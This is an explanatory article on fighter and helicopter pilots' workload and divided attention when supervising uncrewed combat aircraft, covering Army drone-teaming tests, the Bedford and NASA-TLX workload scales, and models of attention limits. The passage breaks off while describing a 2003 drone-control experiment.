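# Pilot workload and divided attention when commanding autonomous aircraft in combat

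## The pilot's job when uncrewed aircraft are added

The US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps are preparing to have fighter pilots command autonomous aircraft from the cockpit, and US Army helicopter crews have had some control over drones in flight since about 2014. The pilot keeps every duty of an ordinary combat flight and must also direct the uncrewed aircraft, monitor them, and step in when something goes wrong. It is still uncertain how much attention the added duties take from the existing ones, and whether missions go better or worse as a result.

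A combat pilot's workload is already heavy before uncrewed aircraft are added. The pilot flies and navigates, holds formation, talks on the radio, watches for threats, and aims and fires weapons. The historian Peter Aleshire thought the amount of information was the hardest thing about flying the F-16, a fighter that usually carries one person. In a passage reprinted in Task & Purpose's *What it might be like for Air Force fighter pilots* (2022), he counted 20 items on the head-up display, the glass screen in the pilot's line of sight, and about 16 choices on the switches of the control stick. At the same time, the pilot hears radio calls from the other jets and from controllers on the ground and in radar aircraft.

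Designers have reduced pilots' workload before. Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot at the Mitchell Institute, an air power think tank, points to the F-4 Phantom of the 1960s, which needed a second crew member to manage its sensors and weapons. The more advanced F-15 that followed mostly flew with only a pilot. She credits better processing and human factors engineering, the practice of fitting equipment to the people who use it. Air forces now hope to make commanding uncrewed aircraft manageable too, though it adds much more to the pilot's job.

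The uncrewed aircraft being added is the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), a military jet designed to fight alongside a crewed aircraft and carry out orders with little supervision. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025) lists its possible missions as air-to-air combat, ground attack, electronic warfare, targeting and reconnaissance. The "own aircraft" is the supervising pilot's crewed aircraft.

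Flying with CCAs is a form of human-autonomy teaming, in which people share work with machines that can plan and act on their own within limits. The pilot's role is supervisory control, which means setting goals for an automated system, watching it and stepping in when needed. Supervision replaces the one continuous task of steering a drone by hand with many short tasks, and the pilot often cannot choose when to do them because a failure or a new threat determines the timing.

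### Levels of control over a drone

Army helicopter crews did a simpler version of this job first. The Army uses a five-step scale, called "level of interoperability", to describe what a crew can do with a drone. The Federation of American Scientists' *Interoperability Levels* lists all five levels.

| Level | What the crew can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Receive the drone's data second-hand |
| 2 | Receive its video or other sensor data directly |
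| 3 | Also control the sensor |
| 4 | Also control the aircraft's flight |
| 5 | Also launch and recover it |

Apache crews use Levels 2 to 4. The AH-64E Apache is a two-seat attack helicopter, and its usual partner is the MQ-1C Gray Eagle, a large reconnaissance drone that can also carry missiles. Steven Frazee, an Apache instructor pilot, described in the U.S. Army's *Aviation Digest* (2014) his battalion's first week working with Gray Eagles in Afghanistan. The training course had given Apache crews 40 hours in the classroom and 18 hours in a simulator. On the ground, the Level 2 video link worked on the first attempt. Level 3, which the crews tried from the front seat, took several attempts because they had to set up the data link and get approval in the right order. It also needed a much stronger signal.

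A safety restriction then limited the crews to Level 2 in flight. At the end of the week, an Apache fired a Hellfire missile and hit a range target that the Gray Eagle's operator had handed over. The Army lifted the restriction that summer. Frazee, who took part, reports no workload measurements, but the account shows that giving a crew more control over a drone can add procedures they must complete before it is useful to them.

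Tests later that year achieved Level 4 in flight. *Unmanned aircraft soar with new capabilities for Apache teaming* (Hawkins, 2014) describes how a ground control station passed supervised control of the drone to the Apache while both aircraft were flying. An engineer on the Apache programme likened the drone's operator on the ground to a third crew member. Any comparison with fighters has to account for this help, because the Apache had two people on board and a trained drone operator on the ground, whereas the pilot of an F-22 flies alone. The Air Force wants software to do most of what the ground operator did. It is also developing portable command posts for CCAs, so some supervision may yet happen outside the cockpit. Air Force Materiel Command reported tests of five vendors' prototypes in August 2026.

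The levels are a poor guide to how hard a crew has to work. A crew is at Level 4 whether it draws a drone's route point by point or assigns an area to search and leaves the route to the software. The level also doesn't depend on how many aircraft the crew controls. Newer interface standards from the U.S. Army (2026) cover autonomous and collaborative behaviour, and include a handover process that lets one platform work with several others at once.

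The U.S. Army calls the pairing of crewed and uncrewed aircraft "manned-unmanned teaming", which can mean anything from a shared video feed to full control of the flight path. Jeff Meinders, who observed exercises at an Army training centre in Germany, warned in the 2014 issue of the U.S. Army bulletin that drone operators, helicopter crews and ground commanders did not all mean the same thing by the term. Human-autonomy teaming is narrower because the machine must be able to do some of the planning.

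### One order from start to finish

A mock cockpit that the manufacturer Collins Aerospace showed at a conference in September 2022 gives a usable example of a single order. A reporter from Task & Purpose took the seat and "flew" with six CCAs, callsign Minion. The mission was to destroy a surface-to-air missile site and to jam the enemy's systems. Minion 2 went in to jam, and then a sensor failure stopped it from jamming. A pilot who wants the jamming back has to go through roughly these steps:

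1. Notice the need. The pilot must see on a display that Minion 2 has stopped jamming, or an alert must break into whatever the pilot is doing.
2. Choose an aircraft. Icons in the mock cockpit marked which CCAs carried bombs and which carried jammers. Whether a particular jammer is close enough, and whether the mission can spare it, takes more thought.
3. Enter the task. Here that meant two entries on a touchscreen, one to put Minion 2 into a holding pattern and one to give its job to Minion 4. The pilot's eyes are on the screen and one hand is off the controls. Researchers call this head-down time, time spent looking at displays inside the cockpit instead of outside.
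4. Confirm it. The pilot makes sure that the right aircraft has the right order. A mistake is cheap to correct at this point and may be expensive later.
5. Return to flying. The pilot picks up the own aircraft's flight path, the threats and the radio again, all of which have moved on in the meantime.
6. Check the result. Some time later the pilot has to remember to look back and see whether Minion 4 is jamming.

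Step 3 is the easiest to observe and time. But the pilot has to keep noticing and checking even when sending no orders, and this work increases with the number of aircraft. Orders also overlap. In the demonstration, Minion 5 lost the use of its weapons, the enemy shot down Minions 3 and 4, and a cyberattack disabled the weapons on the pilot's own aircraft. A pilot could easily be at step 2 for one aircraft and step 6 for another when a missile warning arrives.

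To help pilots choose, Collins had included software that estimated the chance of mission success and proposed a remedy, which the pilot could accept or override. Britt Hurst, the former F-15 pilot who presented the cockpit for Collins, said that pilots would still have to check the proposal mentally. The software might therefore shorten step 2 but add a new task.

This was a sales demonstration, and it provides almost no evidence about workload. Hurst, not the reporter, entered the order. The example does show where a pilot's attention goes and which steps a designer might shorten or remove.

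### Two design choices

Designers can change the job in two main ways. One is interface placement, meaning where, and through which sense, the pilot gives orders and receives information. The pilot might give orders by voice or through controls on a tablet, a fixed panel, the helmet display or the stick. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, reports that work so far has concentrated on touchscreens like tablets, amid much debate. The Collins cockpit also used the sense of touch to inform the pilot, with a seat that vibrated on the side from which a missile threatened. Placement mostly affects how the pilot notices a problem and enters an order, including how far the eyes travel and whether a hand has to leave the controls. According to the Congressional Research Service, the House Armed Services Committee directed a briefing on the interfaces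 for CCA operators.

The other is delegation level, which is how much of a task's planning the pilot leaves to the machine. At a low level, the pilot tells Minion 4 where to fly, how high, and when to start jamming. At a high level, the pilot asks for a certain radar to stay jammed, and the software decides which aircraft does it. If Minion 2 then failed, the pilot might not need to give a new order. The software would send a replacement and report the change, and the pilot would only have to notice the change and check it. Both could become harder, since the pilot would not have made the plan.

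The Air Force is leaning towards having pilots give high-level commands. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that an F-22 pilot gave "high-level directives" to an FQ-44, one of the new CCAs, in flight in October 2026. Pilots' preferences seem to have moved the same way. A panel covered in Autonomy Global's *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen* recalled that pilots at first wanted as much information and detailed control as possible, but asked for less data after repeated practice, much of it in simulation. This is some evidence that they became more confident, but it doesn't show whether the pilots who saw less data also missed more.

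The choice of controls and the level of delegation affect each other. A pilot can draw a route on a touchscreen map faster than describe it by voice, but a short spoken command may be enough if the software plans the route. The location of the controls will also matter less to a pilot who gives three orders in a mission than to one who gives thirty. An experiment that moves the controls and raises the level of delegation at the same time cannot separate their effects.

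### The American programme in December 2026

The Air Force has ordered its first CCAs before fully settling either choice. On 17 June 2026 it announced production contracts for two designs, the General Atomics FQ-42 and the Anduril FQ-44. Secretary of the Air Force Troy Meink said in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* that the service planned to buy over 150 combat-capable CCAs by the end of the decade. The intended fleet is about 1,000. In September the service added a nearer target of at least 500 by 2032, which Trevithick (2026) described as a step up from its recent plans in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*. The aircraft should start entering service around the end of the decade. F-22 pilots are due to command them first, followed by pilots of the F-35 and the future F-47.

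The U.S. Air Force wants a CCA that needs only minimal direction from the pilot it accompanies, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. How close the first aircraft come to that depends heavily on the software that flies the missions. The service is buying this software separately from the aircraft and plans to pick a main supplier by summer 2027. Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI are competing, and part of the payment will depend on feedback from operators.

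The number of CCAs per pilot is also unsettled. In 2023 an Air Force official described a notional fleet of 1,000 CCAs, assuming two for each of about 500 advanced fighters. By January 2025 Joseph Kunkel, an Air Force general, was saying that the workable ratio had turned out bigger than expected. *Now CCAs Can Do Things 'We Didn't Think Were Possible'*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports his remark and a statement by Jim Taiclet, the head of Lockheed Martin, that an F-35 could already control up to eight drones. The Mitchell Institute had suggested six or seven. Trevithick writes that past proposals ranged from three to eight per fighter and that the Air Force's present expectation is unclear.

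None of these figures is a measured human limit. The ratio of two was an assumption for sizing a fleet. Taiclet, whose company builds the F-35, was talking about how many drones can be controlled from the jet. A pilot in combat may be able to supervise far fewer.

On 1 December 2026, Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, the military deputy in the Air Force's acquisition office, raised the same worry at I/ITSEC, a military simulation and training conference. He said operators in general already face a "massive cognitive load" that overwhelms them in real time. Trevithick reports that Cropsey also said of the planned network of crewed and uncrewed aircraft that "we risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected". He wants decisions in battle to feel as simple as using a phone, however complex the underlying systems are.

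Cropsey gave no measurements, and this is one official's judgement, though his office buys the aircraft. His concern also differs slightly from the problem that autonomy software is meant to solve. "Minimal direction" refers to the orders a pilot has to give, but Cropsey was talking mainly about how one person has to decide where to point and what to shoot using data from a great many sensors. A CCA that flies itself perfectly could still add to the data the pilot has to handle.

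## Workload and how it is measured

An official who warns of a "massive cognitive load" could mean that pilots have too many tasks, that the tasks take too much effort, that the pilots feel under strain, or that they make mistakes. These often occur together in combat, but each can change without the others, so a study that measures only one may reveal little about the rest.

Task load is the demands placed on a person, such as the number and timing of tasks. An observer can measure it without looking at the pilot, for example by counting six CCAs, two radio frequencies and a new order every minute. Workload is the effort those demands require from a particular person at a particular moment. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, calls it the cost to the operator of accomplishing the mission. The same task load can produce a much higher workload for a novice than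 for a practised pilot, or for a tired pilot than for a fresh one. Stress is a reaction to danger or pressure. It often comes with high workload, but a passenger in an aircraft under fire can be highly stressed and have no workload. Performance is how well the person does the job.

Performance can hold steady while workload climbs because a pilot usually has spare capacity, meaning attention left over for additional tasks. Suppose a pilot has to stay within 100 feet of an assigned altitude while supervising first one CCA, then two, then three. With one CCA, the pilot answers every radio call at once and checks the fuel every few minutes. With two, the altitude is as steady as before, but the pilot answers late and has stopped checking the fuel. With three, the altitude is still steady, but the pilot has missed two calls. An evaluator who recorded only altitude would score the three flights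 the same. But if a missile warning sounded, the pilot could deal with it without dropping another task only on the flight with one CCA.

Roth, Klein and colleagues (2022) warn in *Methods and Measures to Evaluate Technologies that Influence Aviator Decision Making and Situation Awareness*, a review for the US Army's aeromedical laboratory, that a pilot who performs well under very high workload may be unable to handle any further challenge. Hart points out that watching for rare events looks undemanding but can take a lot of effort, partly because it is boring. A pilot whose CCAs need few orders might be in that position, so a low count of orders doesn't prove that workload is low.

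### The Bedford scale

The simplest way to find out how much capacity a pilot had left is to ask. The Bedford scale, which takes its name from a British aircraft research site, turns the answer into a number from 1 to 10. Pilots first work through up to three yes-or-no questions:

1. Was it possible to complete the task? If not, the rating is 10.
2. Was the workload tolerable? If not, the rating is 7, 8 or 9.
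3. Was the workload satisfactory, with no reduction in spare capacity? If not, the rating is 4, 5 or 6. If so, it is 1, 2 or 3.

They then choose the description in that group that fits best. The version below is slightly shortened from the one Durbin and Hicks (2009) gave to helicopter crews in *AH-64D Apache Longbow Aircrew Workload Assessment for Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Employment*.

| Rating | What the pilot reports |
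|---|---|
| 1 | Insignificant workload |
| 2 | Low workload |
| 3 | Enough spare capacity for all desirable additional tasks |
| 4 | Too little spare capacity to attend to additional tasks easily |
| 5 | Reduced spare capacity; additional tasks get less attention than they should |
| 6 | Little spare capacity, and little attention for additional tasks |
| 7 | Very little spare capacity, but no doubt about keeping up the main tasks |
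| 8 | Almost no spare capacity; hard to keep up the effort |
| 9 | No spare capacity; serious doubt about keeping up the effort |
| 10 | Pilot abandoned the task |

The steps between ratings are uneven. A rise from 6 to 7 takes the workload from tolerable to intolerable, while a rise from 7 to 8 is a matter of degree. This makes averages hard to interpret. A mission rated 5 throughout has the same average as one in which two-thirds of the ratings were 3 and the rest were 9, but the second is probably more dangerous.

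The Army wrote the scale into its requirements for the Apache Block III, later named the AH-64E. The cockpit had to keep the crew's rating at or below 6, and ideally at or below 5. This guards against overload but doesn't require much spare capacity, since a crew member at 5 meets the ideal while reporting that additional tasks do not get the attention they should.

Bedford ratings are quick to collect, and pilots understand them. But they depend on pilots' ability to judge their own spare capacity, and they don't show what caused the workload.

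### The NASA Task Load Index

People differ in what they mean by workload. For one pilot it is mostly time pressure, for another mostly mental effort, and a single overall rating does not distinguish between them. The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) addresses this problem by splitting workload into six parts. Hart and Staveland introduced it in the 1988 chapter *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, drawing on 16 experiments that ranged from simple laboratory tasks to simulated flight.

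According to NASA's manual for the index, the person first rates each of the six parts from 0 to 100 in steps of five. The person then sees the parts in all 15 possible pairs and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the task's workload. Each part's weight is the number of times it was picked, from 0 to 5. The overall score is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by 15.

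Here is the calculation for an imaginary pilot who has just supervised several CCAs through an attack:

| Part | What the pilot rates | Rating | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | Thinking, deciding, searching | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | Physical activity | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | Time pressure | 75 | 4 | 300 |
| Performance | Own success, from good (0) to poor (100) | 40 | 3 | 120 |
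| Effort | How hard it was to reach that level of performance | 60 | 2 | 120 |
| Frustration | Irritation, discouragement, stress | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Total | | 325 | 15 | 990 |

The weighted score is 990/15 = 66. The plain average of the six ratings is 325/6, or about 54. The weighted score is higher because this pilot gave the most weight to the two parts with the highest ratings. If the pilot had chosen differently in the 15 pairs, the same six ratings could have produced any score from about 40 to 68.

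The paper *Weight watchers* objects that the paired comparisons used to set the weights give people no direct way to call two parts equally important. If the pilot's choices are consistent, the weights have to be 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 in some order. The top part then always gets a third of the total weight and the bottom part gets none, even if the pilot thought all six mattered about equally. Many researchers skip the weights and use the plain average, called Raw TLX. Hart found 29 studies that compared the two versions. The raw version was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest, and she concluded that "you can take your pick". A reader comparing scores from two studies still has to know which version each one used, because a gap of 12 points can come from the method alone.

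A score of 66 on the NASA Task Load Index doesn't show whether the pilot was overloaded. Hart reviewed 550 studies that used or discussed the index and thought the field was still a long way from a "redline", a score above which workload is too high. Ratings also depend on the other tasks in the experiment. A task feels easier after a harder one, and people stretch or compress their use of the scale to fit the range of tasks. The index works best for comparing conditions that the same pilots have flown. Its six separate ratings are often more useful to a designer than the total. A high rating for time pressure suggests giving the pilot more warning or fewer orders, while a high rating for frustration may point to a badly designed menu.

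Pilots can't fill in a form during combat, so they give most workload ratings afterwards. The delay may matter less than it seems. NASA's manual cites a helicopter simulation and a supervisory control simulation in which the ratings people gave later, while watching a replay, agreed closely with those they had given during the task.

### Secondary tasks and signals from the body

An experimenter can measure workload without relying on the pilot's opinion by adding a second, less important task and seeing how well the pilot does it. For example, the pilot might respond to spoken prompts while flying the mission. If the responses become slower or less accurate, the mission is probably taking up more of the pilot's attention. In one technique, designed to test situation awareness, the pilot sees a prompt and presses a key when ready for a question. Roth and colleagues note that the delay before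 the key press can also measure workload while the mission is still running.

A second task used to measure workload also changes it by adding to the task load. Pilots may decide to ignore the second task, or may concentrate on it so much that their flying suffers. It also tests only one kind of spare capacity. For example, a pilot may be able to answer a spoken question but have no time to look at another display. Pilots already handle radio calls as part of the job, so using these as the second task avoids some of this problem. The experimenter can vary the number of calls and time the replies without giving the pilot anything artificial to do.

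Sensors on the body interrupt the pilot less and can record throughout a mission. In the research that Roth and colleagues reviewed, heart rate, the variation in time between heartbeats, and blood pressure all correlated with other measures of workload. But emotion, stress and fatigue also affect the heart, and a fighter pilot's heart beats faster in a hard turn. If a pilot's heart rate jumps when a CCA fails, the cause could be the work of replacing it or simply alarm.

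Pupils tend to widen with mental effort, but they also respond to light, which changes all the time in a cockpit. The reviewers found mixed results for pupil size as a measure of workload, and also for how long and how often the eyes rest on things. Roth and colleagues think eye trackers are better at showing where attention goes than how much work the person is doing.

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It has tracked changes in workload among air traffic controllers. Workload doesn't have its own area of the brain, so there is no one place to measure it. A brain response called the P300 can show that an event surprised someone, but not what the person had failed to understand. All these signals need a good deal of processing, and they vary so much between people that researchers have to compare each person with his or her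 own baseline.

Roth and colleagues advise against relying on physiological signals alone and recommend combining them with performance and ratings. In *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Rauffet (2021) combines physiological and behavioural data to classify an operator's workload during the task, so that an autonomous system could detect when the operator is in difficulty. A wrong reading would be more serious in flight than in an experiment, because it might cause the software to hold back information that a CCA pilot needed.

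### The Apache simulator study

The study by Durbin and Hicks is a good test of these measures because it used several of them on the same crews and got conflicting results. The Army Research Laboratory ran it in the summer of 2007 to find out whether Apache crews could control a drone at Levels 2 to 4 with a tolerable workload. Ten AH-64D pilots, with between 550 and 1,620 hours in the aircraft, trained for two days and then flew ten missions in a simulator, escorting an air assault in daylight over a computer model of Afghan terrain.

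In an Apache, the pilot sits in the back and mainly flies, while the copilot-gunner sits in front and mainly runs the sensors and weapons. In this study, the copilot-gunner also controlled the drone. An operator at a separate workstation could also fly the drone and talk to the crew over the intercom.

After each mission, the crew members gave Bedford workload ratings for about 30 tasks, such as navigating, detecting targets and firing missiles. Two Army pilots, each with over 3,000 flight hours, watched copies of all the cockpit displays and listened to the radio, then gave their own Bedford ratings for each mission as a whole.

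| Average Bedford rating | Copilot-gunner | Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Crews, missions with the drone | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Crews, estimate for similar missions without the drone | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Expert observers, missions with the drone | 4.9 | 4.3 |

All these averages met the Army's requirement of at most 6 and the ideal of at most 5, and Durbin and Hicks concluded that the workload was tolerable. But the crews' average of just under 3 means they had enough spare capacity for any other task they wanted to do, while the observers' average of 4.9 means additional tasks were not getting the attention they should. The observers' median for the copilot-gunner was 5, so at least half of their ratings for that seat were 5 or higher.

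### Why the crews and the observers disagreed

The difference in how the ratings were averaged explains little of the gap. The crews' figures average many tasks, some of them easy, while the observers rated whole missions. But the crews also rated the escort mission as a whole, and that average was 3 in both seats.

Durbin and Hicks suggest that the observers rated workload higher because they could see where every friendly and enemy vehicle was and noticed mistakes that the crew did not. The laboratory had found the same pattern in earlier simulations and field tests, and Durbin and Hicks called for more work on its cause. The observers were probably not biased against the aircraft, since they came from the Army office that represented Apache users and the one that managed the Apache programme.

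The observers and researchers noted problems that the ratings leave out. Copilot-gunners let the Apache's own sight drift to the end of its travel and occasionally left radio calls unanswered. Some asked for Level 4 control of the drone but were then too busy to take it. As the mission went on, one stopped checking the weapons page before firing. Another crew did not know which flight mode the drone was in until after firing its first missile. Several flew close to the targets or right over them, or fired missiles from outside the permitted angles and distances. Even so, the observers rated all ten missions successful.

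This is a real case of the altitude example. The mission outcomes gave no sign of trouble, while smaller tasks went undone. Dropping a task, known as task shedding, also reduces the effort a person feels. A copilot-gunner who lets the sight drift and misses a call, perhaps without knowing it, may honestly report a low workload because letting those tasks go kept it low.

The observers' ratings have a different weakness. Observers had to infer the crew's effort from what the crew did, including its mistakes, and an observer who blames overload for a mistake that had another cause will rate workload too high. Durbin and Hicks attributed the badly placed missile shots to limited training and to display symbols that did not show the positions of helicopter, drone and target clearly enough. One observer wrote that a crew's workload seemed low but that the crew had lost track of the situation.

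The true workload may lie between the two sets of ratings, but the study can't show where. A formal secondary task, such as timed replies to planned radio calls, would have helped. The unanswered calls are some evidence for the observers' view that the copilot-gunners' spare capacity had shrunk. The crews missed calls only occasionally, though, and Durbin and Hicks don't report how many they missed or how many they would have missed without a drone.

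Averages also hide how unevenly the work is spread over a mission. The copilot-gunners operated a switch about 609 times per mission, an average of once every eight seconds. The pilots didn't think this excessive, but the switch presses often came in clumps. Ratings were uneven too. The back-seat pilots rated evasive manoeuvres at 5, well above their overall rating of 2.9, and one crew member commented that evading was too demanding to combine with using the drone.

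### Where the copilot-gunners looked

The copilot-gunners wore eye trackers. During drone missions, they spent 49% of the time looking at the drone's video, 19% at the display with the tactical map, 14% at the Apache's own sight and 6% outside. In the single baseline mission, flown without the drone, the copilot-gunner spent 78% of the time looking at the Apache's own sight and 2% outside.

Copilot-gunners seem to have had their heads down almost all the time even without a drone. The drone's video mostly replaced the Apache's sight as the picture they watched. With only one baseline mission, the difference between 6% and 2% could easily be chance. The crews' impressions don't quite match the eye-tracking data. 80% of the copilot-gunners said they had looked inside more than on a mission without a drone, though they said the difference was small.

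One pilot in an Apache can stay head-down because the other looks outside. The researchers estimated from video that the back-seat pilots looked outside about 75% of the time. A fighter pilot who flies alone has to do both jobs. The simulator may also have made it easier to stay head-down. Durbin and Hicks point out that it lacked some of the cues at the edge of vision that a real aircraft provides, and that pilots know they can't die in a simulator.

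### The weak comparison with missions without a drone

The crews' workload ratings suggest that having a drone made the copilot-gunner's job slightly easier (2.6 with a drone, 3.0 without). This difference was statistically significant (p = .006), meaning chance alone would rarely produce one so consistent. The difference for back-seat pilots (2.9 with a drone, 2.8 without) was not significant.

But the figures for missions without the drone are estimates. The crews did not fly a matching set of missions with only the Apache's own sensors, so they judged from experience how much workload such missions would have involved. Some pilots may have been thinking of real flights, with real danger and bad weather, and others of old training flights. They also knew what the study was about when they gave both ratings. The significance test shows only that the copilot-gunners fairly consistently believed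 the drone missions were easier. Showing that the missions were easier would have required the same crews to fly similar missions both ways, some with the drone first and some without it first. The missions also became harder as the study went on, so difficulty increased along with practice.

The crews' explanation of how more equipment could mean less work is nonetheless plausible. They said that managing another sensor added tasks, but the drone's steep view made targets easier to find than the shallow view from the Apache's own sight. The video often arrived before or just after take-off, so the crew knew early what was ahead. It also let them work from farther away, which gave them more time. A single Bedford rating can't show that the number of tasks rose while some of them became easier and less hurried. The NASA-TLX, which rates mental demand and time pressure separately, could have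 shown this, but Durbin and Hicks didn't use it.

The ratings for individual tasks fit this account. Copilot-gunners rated target detection at 4 without the drone and 2 with it. Their rating for acquiring and engaging targets fell from 4 to 3, and their rating for firing a Hellfire missile stayed at 3. Some crew members said shooting was harder with the drone because the helicopter fired the missile while the drone marked the target with its laser from somewhere else, and both aircraft had to be in the right place.

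The back-seat pilots' ratings partly went the other way. With the drone, they rated communications, tactical navigation and low-level flying 3 instead of 2, and managing information 4 instead of 3. Eighty percent of them said the missions needed more coordination between the two seats, and some copilot-gunners mentioned handing over radio calls and other jobs. Some of the work may therefore have moved to the back seat, and averaging the two pilots' ratings would hide that. The differences are small, though, the numbers are rounded, and half of them are estimates.

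### What later Apache tests found

Later tests used real helicopters but provide little evidence on how drones affect workload. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, summarises these tests in its annual reports. *Apache*, in the report for fiscal year 2010, covers a November 2009 test in which two Apaches and a stand-in drone completed nine of 12 missions. It reports that the drone improved the crews' awareness but gives no workload results.

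The 2012 test came closest to the comparison that Durbin and Hicks lacked. Old and new Apaches flew 28 missions against a live opposing force, and the planners varied whether crews had a Gray Eagle to help them. DOT&E's *Apache* for that year reports that the new Apaches found targets and fired Hellfires from farther away, and succeeded more often, when the drone's video showed something they could act on. Crews had some trouble getting and keeping control of the drone's sensor. The summary does not report crew workload.

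Two years later testers did measure workload, with both the NASA-TLX and the Bedford scale. DOT&E's *Lot 4 AH-64E Apache Attack Helicopter Follow-on Operational Test and Evaluation Report* (2014) describes 22 missions by 12 pilots in Florida. This time the planners varied whether crews received target positions over Link 16, a military data network, and did not vary drone control. The test is therefore better evidence about handling data from outside the aircraft than about commanding a drone, though a CCA pilot will have to cope with both.

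After the practice missions, pilots reported a normal workload on the NASA-TLX and a low to moderate one on the Bedford scale. The extra data from the network reduced workload when there were few targets, because it helped crews find them, but increased it when there were many, because the copilot-gunner had to sort through a crowded display. DOT&E's *AH-64E*, the office's short summary from the same year, puts the turning point at five targets, while the full report divides its missions at ten. The test team had also added false targets to keep the data from being unrealistically perfect, and crews often complained that these wasted time. The data had no measurable effect on mission success, although 22 missions are too few to rule out a modest one. An evaluator who looked only at outcomes would therefore have missed the change in workload.

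The two scales sometimes gave different results. NASA-TLX scores fell as the test went on, but Bedford ratings did not. The pilots named time pressure and criticism of their own performance as the main sources of workload. If practice made them happier with their performance, their NASA-TLX scores would fall even if their spare capacity stayed the same. The number of targets had a clear effect on NASA-TLX scores (p = 0.02) but not on Bedford ratings (p = 0.33). DOT&E tested ten effects on each scale and accepted any with a p-value of 0.10 or less, a threshold that about one in ten would meet by chance. Pilots rated day missions as harder than night ones on both scales, but all the night missions came last, so practice may explain the difference.

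In a 2019 test, pilots found the newest Apache, Version 6, easier to use than Version 4 and reported a lower workload. Its better sensors or its new software to help pilots make decisions could have lowered the workload. The improvement should not be credited to better drone control because, according to DOT&E's *AH-64E* for fiscal year 2019, teaming with drones worked poorly in both versions. Sharing video required exacting technical coordination between several organisations before take-off, and the cockpit interfaces were not mature.

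The Army still collects workload ratings when it tests new Apache cockpit designs. *Early Soldier feedback plays a vital role in user interface prototype testing* (Knighten, 2025) describes ten Apache pilots who flew simulated missions with an interface for detecting and countering hostile drones. The pilots judged the interface nearly ready to install. The article gives no workload scores, and the pilots were defending themselves against drones, not commanding them.

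## Attention switching and awareness

An Apache copilot-gunner who doesn't answer a radio call may be too overloaded to respond, or too absorbed in a display to notice it. A workload rating doesn't distinguish between these explanations. An overloaded gunner needs fewer tasks, while an absorbed one might only need a more noticeable alert.

*Discrete task switching in overload* (Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria, 2015) distinguishes doing two tasks at once, such as driving and talking, from doing them in turn because doing both together is impossible. A pilot who appears to hold formation and enter a route on a tablet at the same time might actually look at the tablet for two seconds, the other aircraft for one, then the tablet for two more. While looking at the tablet, the pilot isn't watching the other aircraft. This is attention switching, which means moving from one task or display to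 another, including the time needed to resume the interrupted task.

### Three accounts of the limit

Psychologists have at least three explanations for why people can do only so much at once. *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment* (Wickens, Dixon and Chang, 2003) describes three and tests them on pilots controlling drones.

According to the single-channel account, the mind works on only one task at a time. If an order to a CCA takes four seconds and a correction to the pilot's position in formation takes three, the two together take seven seconds, however the pilot interleaves them. Much of the support comes from laboratory experiments in which two signals arrive close together and people respond late to the second. In a milder version of the account, the limit applies only to choosing a response, so a person could see two signals at once but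 not decide what to do about both at the same time.

In the single-pool account, attention is a limited stock of effort that a person can divide among tasks. Two easy tasks can overlap, so the order and the correction might take only four seconds in total, but two hard tasks interfere because together they need more effort than the person has. Daniel Kahneman, who developed this idea in the 1970s, thought people could increase the supply somewhat by trying harder.

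According to the separate-resources account, which Wickens helped to develop, seeing and hearing draw on partly different resources, and so do speaking and acting with the hands. The account also separates spatial thinking from verbal thinking, and perceiving from responding. How much two tasks interfere therefore depends on what kind of tasks they are as well as how hard they are. Drivers, for example, can listen to the news much more easily than they can read it.

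### What the accounts predict for touch and voice

A pilot flying in formation may have to send a CCA into a holding pattern. Formation flying occupies the pilot's eyes and hands and requires a good deal of spatial judgement. The accounts make different predictions about giving the order on a touchscreen or by voice.

| Account | Order by touch | Order by voice |
|---|---|---|
| Single channel | Flying waits while the pilot works on the order | The same delay, unless speaking is quicker |
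| Single pool | Flying suffers if the order is hard to enter | The same harm, unless speaking is easier |
| Separate resources | Flying suffers because both tasks need eyes and hands | Flying suffers less, but the order competes with radio calls |

Only the separate-resources account predicts that voice will disturb the flying less even when the two orders take equally long and are equally hard. An experimenter would struggle to match them in this way, because a spoken order may require the pilot to remember an exact phrase and then wait to find out whether the system interpreted it correctly. On any of the accounts, a pilot who gives the order by voice still has to decide which CCA to send.

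Physical limits can force a pilot to do one thing at a time, even if the pilot has the mental capacity to do two. For example, a pilot can't look at a tablet and at another aircraft well off to the side at the same time. Wickens and colleagues make a similar point about an earlier experiment by Liao and Moray, which seemed to support the single-channel account. Participants had to take a hand off the joystick to respond to the other tasks, so they could not have kept steering whatever their mental capacity.

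Some direct evidence favours voice. In a 1983 experiment that Wickens and colleagues summarise, people followed a moving target by hand while doing a memory task, and answering by hand disrupted the tracking more than answering aloud. The answers in that laboratory task were short, and a spoken order to a CCA may be longer. Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, still list the choice between voice and touch as an open question for pilots commanding drones. They suggest that speaking could free the pilot's eyes, but that a pilot who never touches the map might not remember as well where the drones are.

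### The experiment with one and two drones

The participants in the 2003 experiment were aviation students at the University of Illinois who held at least a private pilot's licence. The abstract lists 24 participants, but the methods section lists 36, with 12 in each of three groups, and the statistics are consistent with 36.

Each drone had its own monitor, joystick and keypad. The monitor showed a camera picture, a map, a message box and four gauges. The pilots had three jobs on every mission:

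- Fly to ten targets in turn, circle each one, zoom in and answer a question about it, such as where the tanks stood.
- Search the camera picture along the way for camouflaged bunkers.
- Watch the gauges and report any failure, which lasted about 30 seconds.

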